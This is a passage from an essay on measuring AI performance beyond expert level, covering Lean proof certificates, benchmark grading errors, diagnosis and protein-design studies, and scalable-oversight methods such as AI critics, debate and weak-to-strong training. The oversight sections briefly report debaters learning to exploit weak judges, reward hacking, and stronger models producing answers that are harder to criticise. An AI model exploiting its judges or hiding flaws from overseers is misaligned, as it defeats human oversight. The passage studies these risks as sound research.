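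The paper's theorem concerns what any translator can do. A textbook might define N as the smallest number n for which a particular polynomial equation, containing n and at least nine unknowns, has no solution in natural numbers. It might then set r = 1/(N + 1) and include the statement that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if N exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, neither N nor r exists, and a faithful translator should decline to translate the sentence.

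No program can decide in general whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, because that problem is as hard as the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Deciding whether N exists is harder still, since Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program could always do it, even with access to a device that solved the halting problem. More elaborate definitions make the difficulty grow without limit. So no AI can, for every possible mathematical text, either translate it faithfully or correctly report that no faithful translation exists.

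This result concerns the worst case, so a translator could still succeed on nearly everything mathematicians write and flag the statements it is unsure about. Human translators also have no general method for deciding whether N exists, so the theorem doesn't give experts an advantage over AI. A careful translator could add "if N exists" to the formal statement, which would show readers what the textbook had assumed.

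Careless translation is the more practical danger, and Lean does little to prevent it. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translator that uses this function without checking for an empty set gets N = 0 and r = 1 when no N exists, and the code still compiles. The Riemann certificate avoids these problems because people had written the statement and there was no paper for the code to match.

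### What a certificate leaves out

Lean would certify a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 in the same way as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A model could therefore produce a million certified theorems that nobody has any reason to read. Even a certified proof of an important theorem can be of little use. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a celebrated result about packing spheres in eight dimensions while a human team was already working on it. The team found that tidying up the AI's code was more trouble than discarding it and starting again, still with a lot of help from AI. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, so the code could only be useful by helping people do more mathematics.

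In *Mathematica* (2024), the mathematician David Bessis presents written, formal mathematics as an aid to training people's intuition until difficult ideas seem obvious. By that standard, a proof that nobody understands achieves little, even if it is correct. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners made a similar point in a declaration they initiated in September 2026. Bastounis and colleagues quote its warning that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

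Philosophers disagree about whether such a proof gives people knowledge. In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (2021), Silvia De Toffoli argues that a mathematical justification must be shareable, meaning that other mathematicians can take in the argument and judge it for themselves. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks on the Riemann proof, but nobody could take in its 17 million lines. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey argue that an AI whose workings nobody can inspect doesn't provide mathematical knowledge by itself, but can when people attach a proof checker that follows human methods of checking, even if the proof is too long for anyone to survey.

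Duede and Davey's standard seems the more useful one for judging whether AI has surpassed experts at proving theorems. It separates whether a theorem is true from whether anyone has learned why. Knowing that a theorem is true is very valuable even without an explanation. Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". According to Maier, thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding any of the proof. Results that assume the hypothesis for families of functions beyond those Alpöge and Claude covered remain conditional.

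Most mathematicians cared about the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected its proof to contain ideas they could use elsewhere. Work on extracting those ideas started almost immediately. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a guide with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. It reached 265 pages within two days. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims in the language of classical number theory but proves none of them outright, so readers still depend on the Lean code for the hardest part. RH atlas' *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to the code.

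The Lean certificate doesn't cover explanations written afterwards, so these guides again raise the problem of matching written proofs to formal ones. A well-written but wrong account of why the Riemann hypothesis is true could mislead people for some time. The short version of the code should help, because an expert can realistically study 76,000 lines.

AI can produce results that mathematicians understand. Avigad and colleagues praise Claude's August paper on the zeros of the zeta function and OpenAI's May disproof of a geometry conjecture for contributing to understanding. They note that other mathematicians later built on both. But they call most of the written proofs in OpenAI's October release impenetrable. The difference may come from how much effort people and models put into the writing, so it is weak evidence of a fixed limit on AI's ability to explain.

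Lean doesn't help with finding good new questions. A question isn't true or false, so Lean's kernel has nothing to check. Many people may have to try using a new conjecture or definition before it becomes clear whether the conjecture is worth years of work or the definition belongs in the textbooks. For now, mathematicians make that judgement.

### In what sense AI is better than the best mathematicians

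In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), the mathematician Terence Tao listed about twenty things that people can mean by good mathematics, including solving a major problem, inventing a technique, building a theory, explaining something well and having good taste in problems. He argued that they have no natural ranking. "Better than the best mathematicians" is therefore ambiguous, and checking proofs in Lean can settle only a small part of whether an AI fits that description.

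Formal proof checking can settle whether someone has solved a well-posed problem. In the Riemann case, the kernels certify that the theorem is true, and more than a century and a half of failed attempts is good evidence that the best experts could not prove it unaided. Together these establish that a mathematician working with Claude outperformed the best experts on that problem. They don't show how to divide the credit, because the kernel check doesn't depend on who devised the proof. OpenAI's October results involved much less expert direction, but Buzzard's questions have to be answered separately for each of them.

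A certificate also covers only one proof. It does not show how many wrong proofs the model produced along the way, or whether its next unchecked argument can be trusted. A model could produce certified proofs of a hundred famous conjectures and still be less reliable than an average professor when its work is not checked.

There is no comparable certificate for explaining mathematics, building theories or choosing questions, whether AI or people do the work. Mathematicians judge such work by reading it, arguing about it and seeing what others can do with it. AI may already be very good at some of these tasks, but a claim that it has surpassed the best experts at them would rest on expert opinion, as such claims do in most other fields.

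Premise 4 is therefore false for proofs and still partly true for statements. Experts no longer need to follow a proof to know that it is correct, but they do need to understand what it proves. This is much easier as long as AI answers questions that people have asked, because reading a statement is far easier than proving it. It could become hard again if models start to build their own theories. If a model defined new objects in 10,000 lines of code and proved a theorem about them, a kernel could check the proof within minutes, but an expert would still have to read those lines to find out what the theorem was about.

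## Measuring AI against experts where no proof checker exists

Most fields have no proof checker like Lean, so researchers usually test an AI by comparing its answers with experts' answers. This method counts the experts' mistakes as correct, a weakness Manheim illustrates with the example of a cancer that no doctor can see. Suppose experts write the answer key for 100 questions and get 10 of them wrong. An AI that answers every question correctly will score 90%, while one that copies the experts will score 100%.

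Manheim expects the problem to be worse for treatment than for diagnosis. A follow-up can eventually reveal a missed cancer. But if an AI recommends a drug that the guidelines warn against, doctors will probably refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will find out whether it would have worked better.

### How grading errors distort a score

People who grade answers one at a time reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. Let θ be the AI's true accuracy, s the share of its right answers that graders accept, and α the share of its wrong answers that they accept. The AI's score is then

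r = sθ + α(1 − θ).

The first term counts the right answers that the graders recognise, and the second counts the false accepts.

Take an AI that is right 98% of the time. Some of its right answers contradict what the graders believe, so they accept only 85% of them. They also accept 10% of its wrong answers. Its score is

0.85 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 83.5%.

A weaker AI is right 90% of the time and makes the same mistakes as experts. Its right answers look familiar to the graders, who accept 95% of them. Its wrong answers look familiar too, and the graders accept 30% of those. Its score is

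0.95 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 88.5%.

The weaker AI scores five points higher even though it makes five times as many mistakes. A developer who used these scores as rewards would train the better AI to answer more like the weaker one. This is one way the error floor in Rodriguez Dominguez's theory can arise.

A tester who knows s and α can recover the true accuracy by turning the formula round, as Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) do in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*:

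θ = (r − α) ÷ (s − α).

For the better AI, this gives (0.835 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10) = 98%. But the tester has to measure the graders' error rates on that AI's own answers. Using the weaker AI's rates would give 82%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score of 83.5%.

Measuring those rates requires answers already known to be right or wrong. Choi and colleagues used multiple-choice tests with answer keys, and had eight models judge one another's answers. On a test with text questions, only 6 of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human-checked answers than having people check a random sample, and on a test with images, none would have. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet measuring Sonnet's error rates as a judge well enough would have taken about four times as many human-checked answers as checking a random sample. A judge's overall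 accuracy can be misleading because a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones, and accepts them all, will still be right 98% of the time about an AI that is right 98% of the time.

The people who check the sample also make mistakes. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes a correction for projects where software labels everything, people review a sample, and experts decide the final labels for part of that sample. The method corrects the reviewers' labels using the experts' labels, then corrects the software's labels using the corrected reviews. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, it reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the experts' labels alone.

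The method defines the right label as the one the experts would choose. It can bring a large evaluation up to the standard of the best experts, but it can't detect a mistake those experts share. So above their level, testers can write down the formula for the grading error but can't measure s and α by asking more experts.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

Old medical cases can partly make up for the lack of a proof checker, because later tests have often settled the diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed about 83% of them correctly, compared with about 36% for doctors who could look things up.

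The patients were real, but the consultations were simulated. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the design in an earlier version of the study:

1. The doctor or AI reads two or three sentences about the patient.
2. They ask questions and order tests. A language model with the full case file acts as a gatekeeper and reveals only what they ask for.
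3. They commit to one diagnosis.
4. Another language model compares it with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors with different jobs. One argues against the leading diagnosis, and another looks for cheaper tests. 凤凰网 retells the case of a patient who had been falling for months, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own investigated a nerve disorder and ended with a vague explanation. MAI-DxO proposed scurvy based on the patient's past stomach surgery and low fruit intake, then ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed it.

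Grading errors can't explain a gap of 47 percentage points. When physicians regraded 112 diagnoses from the earlier version, they disagreed with the automatic judge on five. In four of those, the judge had rejected a diagnosis that the physicians considered correct.

The study still doesn't show that the AI is better than the best experts, because it compared the AI with generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). Ordinary tools also seem to improve doctors' scores. Doctors with reference materials scored 36%, while those in the earlier version, who had a median of 12 years' experience, averaged only 20%.

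Another limit is that the evaluation includes only cases that somebody eventually diagnosed, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the AI can diagnose patients whom every specialist has failed. The gatekeeper reinforces this limit because when someone orders a test that the case file doesn't mention, it makes up a result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged only eight, so it is good at imitating medicine as doctors know it. But if an AI had discovered an early sign of a disease that doctors don't know about, the made-up results probably wouldn't include that sign.

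Doctors also do more than name the final diagnosis. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a *JAMA Network Open* study that found models accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible diagnoses. Doctors need that list early because some conditions are too dangerous to leave untreated until test results come back.

The gap was smaller on more typical emergency cases, where MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). A study in *Science* found that OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, outperformed physicians on diagnostic tasks that included real emergency cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) nevertheless recommends such models only as an aid until researchers have tested them on new patients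 as they arrive. Microsoft plans a hospital study, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* notes that the simulation did not show whether patients would do better.

### Tests that models have nearly finished

Even a test with a perfect answer key becomes less useful as models approach full marks. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians. When it came out in late 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The writer Benjamin Todd predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports that models had reached 94% by September.

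When one model scores 94% on a test, a better model can gain at most six points. On a 300-question test, a model that scores 96% gets only six more questions right than one that scores 94%, and that difference can easily arise by chance. Mistakes in the answer key reduce the possible gain further. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model never fails, because a model that fails 1% of such questions has about a 5% chance of answering all 300 correctly.

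FrontierMath also can't show whether a model has surpassed the mathematicians who wrote its problems, since each of them knew the answer to their own problem. A model that solves nearly all the problems covers more of mathematics than any one person could. But AI's work on open problems, which have no answer key, is what showed mathematicians that it could solve problems they couldn't.

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that as models improve, it gets harder to replace a test that no longer separates them. In their account, a question separates two models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. If a stronger model solves 60% of a set of hard questions and a weaker one solves 40%, about 50 such questions will usually show which is stronger. If the two solve 99.5% and 99% of easier questions, it takes about 2,500 to show this as reliably. A question also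 becomes less informative once it or a close variant appears in training data.

Testers therefore need a steady supply of secret questions near the limit of what current models can do. Esposito and Zhang think few people can write them, because the work takes deep knowledge of a field, good judgement about unusual cases and a sense of how models fail. Experts may also have to debate the right answer. According to the paper, ten thousand ordinary annotators couldn't replace a hundred such experts, because most of the annotators' questions would be too easy.

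The paper's evidence comes from the pay of more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who do AI training and evaluation work through the company micro1. They earn more per hour from this work than in their main jobs, and the premium is about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This suggests that top experts are scarce. But the data cover many kinds of AI work besides writing test questions, and the paper assumes that the cost of a question rises ever faster with its difficulty, without measuring this.

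The shortage matters most when the person writing a question has to know the answer. A mathematician can pose an open problem and let a proof checker grade the answer, but someone writing a question about treating a rare disease usually needs to know the right treatment. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping questions secret while they are in use, but publishing how the test works and who runs it. Otherwise, companies have an incentive to steer tests towards whatever their own models do well.

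### Letting events decide

Testers don't need an answer key if something other than an expert determines who was right. The main methods differ greatly in speed and in what they leave out.

| Measure | What it certifies | How long it takes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head contest | Which competitor wins more often | Minutes to days | Skills that don't help to win |
| Forecasts scored against events | How accurate the stated probabilities are | Until the events happen | What would have happened after a different decision |
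| Laboratory test | Whether a design has the measured property | Days to months | Every property that nobody measured |
| Patient outcomes | Whether a treatment helps on average | Months to years | Rare or late effects |
| Check for self-contradiction | That at least one answer is wrong | Seconds | Mistakes that agree with one another |

Contests are the clearest way to measure performance far above the human level. Chess ratings turn the results of games into a scale. Under the usual formula, a player who is d points ahead of an opponent can expect to score

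1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, which is 76% for a lead of 200 and 91% for a lead of 400. If a program is 400 points ahead of another program, which is itself 400 points ahead of a grandmaster, the stronger program should score 99% against the grandmaster even if they never play. Manheim credits such contests for the knowledge that chess programs took about a decade after Deep Blue to become far better than the best grandmasters.

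Adding up leads assumes that strength is a single quantity. If the top program has a weakness that only people exploit, its games against other programs won't reveal it. Few professions have contests with a clear winner. In a trial, the side with the better case may win no matter who argues it, so a fair contest between an AI and a lawyer would require them to swap sides and argue the case again. The AI clearly won the persuasion experiments, but they measured only how many minds were changed, so it could have won with misleading arguments.

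Forecasts extend the same idea to economics, politics and science. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For an event that really has an 80% chance, a forecast of 80% earns on average

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

A forecast of 60% or 100% would score 0.20 on average. An AI therefore gets the best score by giving the true chance, even when every expert disagrees.

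Separating skill from luck takes many events. If an AI gives 80% and an expert gives 70% for events that really have an 80% chance, the AI's average lead is 0.01. It takes about 250 independent events for that lead to be twice the typical effect of chance. Monthly economic figures could supply that many within a few years, but major wars could not. Forecasts also don't show whether a government would have done better with a different policy, which is often what people want to learn from an expert.

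Checks for self-contradiction give the fastest results and the weakest certificate. An AI that gives two rival candidates a 60% and a 50% chance of winning the same election must be wrong about at least one of them, and a tester can see this before anyone votes. Such checks can sometimes estimate accuracy as well. Suppose an AI answers two rewordings of each yes-or-no question, gets 98% right, and makes unrelated mistakes on the two versions. Its answers will disagree on

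2 × 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 3.9%

of the questions, and a tester who knows that it is usually right can work back from this figure to 98%.

The calculation fails if the mistakes come from a false assumption, because the AI will then give the same wrong answer to both versions. The sales forecast that treated euros as dollars would have passed a consistency check, since every total agreed with the others. These checks can expose errors, but they can't show that an AI has surpassed anyone, because a perfectly consistent AI could still be worse than an average expert.

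### Testing designed proteins in the laboratory

Laboratory tests can pick out a few good designs from many bad ones without an expert's opinion. In November 2026 OpenAI published results for small proteins that its GPT-6.2 had designed to attach to particular proteins in the body, as many drugs do. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets. Onava, a partner company, tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one, according to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) ("OpenAI designs proteins with GPT-6: 35 of those tested bound their targets").

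These results don't show performance above the best experts, because no human designers took part. Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) ("OpenAI releases a preprint on protein design with GPT-6") compares the hit rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. That comparison is weak evidence of which method is better unless the targets were equally difficult.

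In a second experiment, OpenAI's models redesigned parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 (70%) bound, and 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of antibody drugs (66%) still bound. The models started from molecules with much of the design already in place, which makes these higher rates less impressive.

A low hit rate isn't necessarily a serious weakness. If each design has a 10.9% chance of binding, 20 designs give a 90% chance of at least one success, and the laboratory test identifies it. A more useful test of whether an AI has surpassed the best designers is to compare its best design with theirs, or to give it a target they have failed to design a binder for.

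Anthropic made the first of these comparisons in an earlier experiment. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that a preview of the company's Mythos model succeeded with 40% of its designs for a protein called RBX1. Human entrants in a competition run by the company Adaptyv Bio had succeeded with 3.7%, and Claude's best design beat the winning entry. The competition's winner may not be the best protein designer alive, and Claude followed instructions people had written on how to run such a project. If the competition's results were already public, Claude could also have learned from them. Still, this is better evidence of AI outperforming leading specialists than either OpenAI's results or Microsoft's study, because laboratory tests determined the result and the comparison included the strongest human entry.

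The advantage didn't extend to every target. The tests confirmed none of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has an unusually smooth surface. The Mythos preview also failed on a target where the less capable Opus 4.8 succeeded, and Anthropic couldn't explain why.

Binding is only one of the properties a drug needs. A protein that stuck to everything would bind its target too, but it would make a terrible medicine. oaoage points out that tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. Each test can confirm another property, but the tests become slower and more expensive as the drug gets closer to patients.

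### Waiting for patient outcomes

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the first patient a dose of rentosertib in what it calls the world's first Phase III trial of a drug developed with generative AI. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Phase III is usually the last and largest stage of testing before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

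The Phase III trial of rentosertib will enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China and follow them for 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) ("First patient enrolled and dosed in the Phase III trial of Insilico's rentosertib"). Patients are randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know which they are receiving. The main measure is how quickly patients lose lung capacity, judged by how much air they can forcefully breathe out. If patients on the drug lose it more slowly than those on the placebo, that will be good evidence that the drug works, whatever experts thought of its design.

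A one-year trial of 320 people is too short and too small to find every problem. If half the patients receive the drug, a side effect that affects one person in a thousand has only about a 15% chance of appearing. Slower loss of lung capacity is also a substitute for what patients care about most, such as living longer and being able to climb the stairs.

Even a successful trial wouldn't show that AI designs drugs better than the best chemists. The trial compares the drug with a placebo and doesn't separate the AI's contribution from that of the scientists who worked with it. Many drugs designed without AI have also passed Phase III. A fair comparison would use success rates across many drugs. If 10% of human-designed candidates succeeded and 20% of AI-designed ones did, researchers would need about 200 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Because each trial takes several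 years, AI could be much better than human drug designers long before researchers could tell.

Some outcomes are known quickly but still don't show how good an AI is. Manheim considers self-driving cars already safer than human drivers because they have fewer accidents. But they must obey the same speed limits as everyone else, so nobody knows whether they would remain safer at much higher speeds. The accident figures could look much the same for a car that drives slightly better than people and one that drives far better.

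### Following up only the disagreements

Testers who must wait to learn the right answers can save work by following up only the cases where the AI and the expert disagree. Suppose an AI and a radiologist each judge whether 10,000 scans show cancer, and they agree on 9,500. They are either both right or both wrong about each of those scans, so those scans don't affect which of them is more accurate. Only the other 500 patients need a follow-up. If the AI is right about 300 of them and the radiologist about 200, the AI is one percentage point more accurate across all 10,000 scans.

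This would catch cancers like the one in Manheim's example. It would also show whether the AI outperforms the best experts, if the human answer came from one of the world's best radiologists or a panel of them. It wouldn't show how often the AI and the human answer were both wrong. The follow-up has to be equally thorough whether the AI or the humans suspected cancer, because doctors who look harder for cancer tend to find more of it.

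The method works less well for treatment, because doctors can give a patient only one of two competing treatments and can't see what the other would have done. A trial could assign patients at random to the AI's recommendation or the doctor's. Ethics committees would probably allow this only when both recommendations seemed reasonable, so a treatment that every doctor considers dangerous would remain untested even if the AI was right to recommend it.

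Some kinds of expert work can't be checked by waiting to see what happens. If an AI and a leading historian disagree about why a war began, later events probably won't show who is right, so somebody has to judge their evidence and arguments.

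## How people can judge work they could not do themselves

People often judge work they couldn't have done. Readers who could never write a novel notice when a plot stops making sense, and a client with no legal training may see that a contract leaves out something the other side promised. Such judgements tend to become less reliable as the work gets further beyond the judge's own ability. In research planning, strategy, law, philosophy and writing, people often have only these judgements to rely on, because no proof checker or timely outcome can show whether the work is right.

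Researchers call the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors "scalable oversight". Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues that collecting more judgements of the same kind can't solve it, because a person's feedback carries only a limited amount of information about what that person wants. Suppose a model has to work out which of 1,024 equally likely goals its user has in mind. That takes as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. If the feedback carries only as much as four, Cao's bound implies that the model will be wrong at least

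1 − (4 + 1) ÷ 10 = 50%

of the time, however many labels its developers collect. To do better, they have to get more out of each judgement, by giving the judge either an easier question or some help.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

Someone who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge its parts. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu et al., 2021) applied this idea to books. A model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People checked each summary only against the passage or summaries it was made from, so they could give feedback without reading the book. The final summaries were as good as human ones for about 5% of books. The model was a version of GPT-3, so this low figure is weak evidence of what the method could achieve today.

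Errors in how the parts of a work fit together are harder to catch than errors within a single part. Each department's section of a business plan can look sound even though three of them rely on the same team of engineers. A plan with 40 sections has 780 pairs that might conflict, and 9,880 groups of three. A long philosophical argument can fail the same way if a key word changes meaning between the first chapter and the last.

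### AI critics

A critic helps a judge by pointing out what to check. One model proposes an answer, a second model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and the judge checks those reasons before deciding. For example, a reader who would have missed that a legal argument ignores an important precedent can look up the precedent once the critic has named it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong. The judges were AI models weaker than the ones they judged. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the model proposing the answers could solve 62.5%.

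Some judges heard only the proposer defend its answer, and others also heard from a critic. The critic improved judging in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges who heard the critic accepted 7 to 10 fewer of every 100 wrong answers and rejected about as many right answers as judges who didn't. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones.

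In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less itself once it had the critic's opinion. Further rounds of argument added nothing in any pairing, so a single independent critique provided nearly all the benefit.

Five pairings are a small sample, and nobody knows whether the result holds for essays or research plans, where the judge can't test the critic's objection by running a program. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented flaws. They also cite evidence that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise. Critics can therefore help people keep up with stronger models only if the critics get better at finding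 flaws at least as fast as the models get better at hiding them. A critic also won't object to false assumptions it shares with the proposer.

### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two equally capable models defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Supporters hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when an able opponent is looking for their weaknesses. The largest recent test with human judges is Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across its experiments, 507 people judged little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each basic trial had three steps:

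1. The judge chose between two statements, one true and one false, and gave a confidence level.
2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words.
3. The judge read the debate and chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%). The benefit of debate therefore seems to come from hearing both sides, not just from reading more about the subject.

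The judges were still wrong about four times in ten. They started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. With roughly a hundred judges per experiment, a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, although the improvement over the starting score is statistically significant. Combining several judges' votes in a weighted count raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

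Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Discussion among judges could also do harm. On panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a mistaken minority switched to it. On more varied panels, the reverse was true.

Training models to win debates might make them better at misleading judges. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 experiment, debate training produced less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. AI can already out-persuade world-championship debaters, so a human judge is safe from being misled only if being right gives a debater an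 advantage that the opponent's skill can't overcome.

That advantage may shrink as models improve. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Developers could also train a model on judgements that they know to be imperfect, and hope that it turns out better than its judges. Burns and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of a human supervisor:

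1. The small model learns a task and labels new examples, making some mistakes.
2. A much stronger model trains on those labels without seeing the correct ones.
3. The researchers test the strong model against the correct answers, and compare it with a copy that trained on correct labels.

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the strong model 78% and the copy 90%, the strong model has closed 18 of the 30 points, or 60% of the gap. In the experiments, GPT-4 learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was clearly better than its supervisor but short of its own full ability. To get this result, the researchers had to encourage GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when the supervisor disagreed.

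The strong model had probably already learned much of the task, and the labels mainly specified which task to do. As with imitation in general, this should work best when the supervisor's mistakes are random, because the strong model can learn a consistent bias as easily as the task.

Another problem is that nobody could carry out the method's third step in philosophy or strategy. A model trained on philosophers' judgements might become a better judge than they are, but without correct answers its developers couldn't measure how much of the gap it had closed.

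### What specialists can rule out

A specialist who can't solve a problem can sometimes confidently rule out an answer. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but sure that the heart isn't the cause, and an engineer may know only that a software fault didn't start in their own component. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give both examples in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, where they use such judgments to estimate an AI's accuracy.

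With four possible answers, the method works like this:

1. Each answer belongs to a different specialist's field.
2. For each question, the tester picks one answer at random and asks only that specialist whether it is right.
3. A "yes" settles the question, while a "no" rules out one answer.
4. The tester counts how often the AI avoided the answers that the specialists ruled out.

Suppose 400 patients each have a disease of the heart, lungs, kidneys or nerves. A specialist chosen at random will be the right one for about 100 of them. For the other 300, the specialist rules out one possibility and nobody makes a diagnosis. In 270 of these 300 cases, or 90%, the AI's diagnosis differs from the one the specialist ruled out.

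The AI isn't right 90% of the time, because wrong diagnoses usually avoid the ruled-out answer too. A right diagnosis always avoids it. A wrong diagnosis is one of three wrong answers, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them, so it avoids the ruled-out answer two times in three. If A is the AI's accuracy and q is the share of cases in which it avoids the ruled-out answer, then

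q = A + ⅔(1 − A), so A = 3q − 2.

When q is 90%, the AI's accuracy is 70%. The AI would be right about 210 of the 300 patients and wrong about 90, and a third of the wrong diagnoses would match the ruled-out answer, which accounts for the 30 matches. For K possible answers, the formula becomes A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Ruling out one answer gives less information than naming the right one. The estimate from these 300 cases has a typical error of about 5 percentage points, twice as large as the error from 300 known diagnoses. Matching the precision of one known answer takes

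1 + (K − 2) ÷ A

exclusions, which is about four in this example. With 16 possible answers and an AI that is right 20% of the time, it takes 71. One of the researchers' tests, which asked a model to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, was close to this, and the estimates from exclusions alone were very unstable. Testers can improve the estimate by combining it with the cases in which a specialist said "yes".

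On questions from a medical licensing exam, the combined estimate of GPT-5-nano's accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.7% from the full answer key. On GPQA, a much smaller test, the estimate was 65.1%, compared with 59.5% from the key. The researchers also used estimates from exclusions to choose between designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs beat hand-made ones on three tests.

However, the researchers generated the exclusions from known answers instead of asking specialists, so none of the exclusions were wrong. Real specialists would make some mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If 5% of the exclusions wrongly rule out the true disease, the AI in the example will seem to be right 61% of the time instead of 70%, and a perfect AI will seem to be right only 85% of the time.

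The method also needs a list that includes the right answer, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that some open-ended problems won't fit this format. For problems that do fit, the method could show that an AI is better than any single doctor at diagnosing problems that cross several fields, but it would not reveal that the AI was right about something every specialist gets wrong.

### How well AI judges research ideas

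AI is still a poor judge of which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the AI safety proposals that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for the test in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test includes only pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores, so these should be the easier comparisons.

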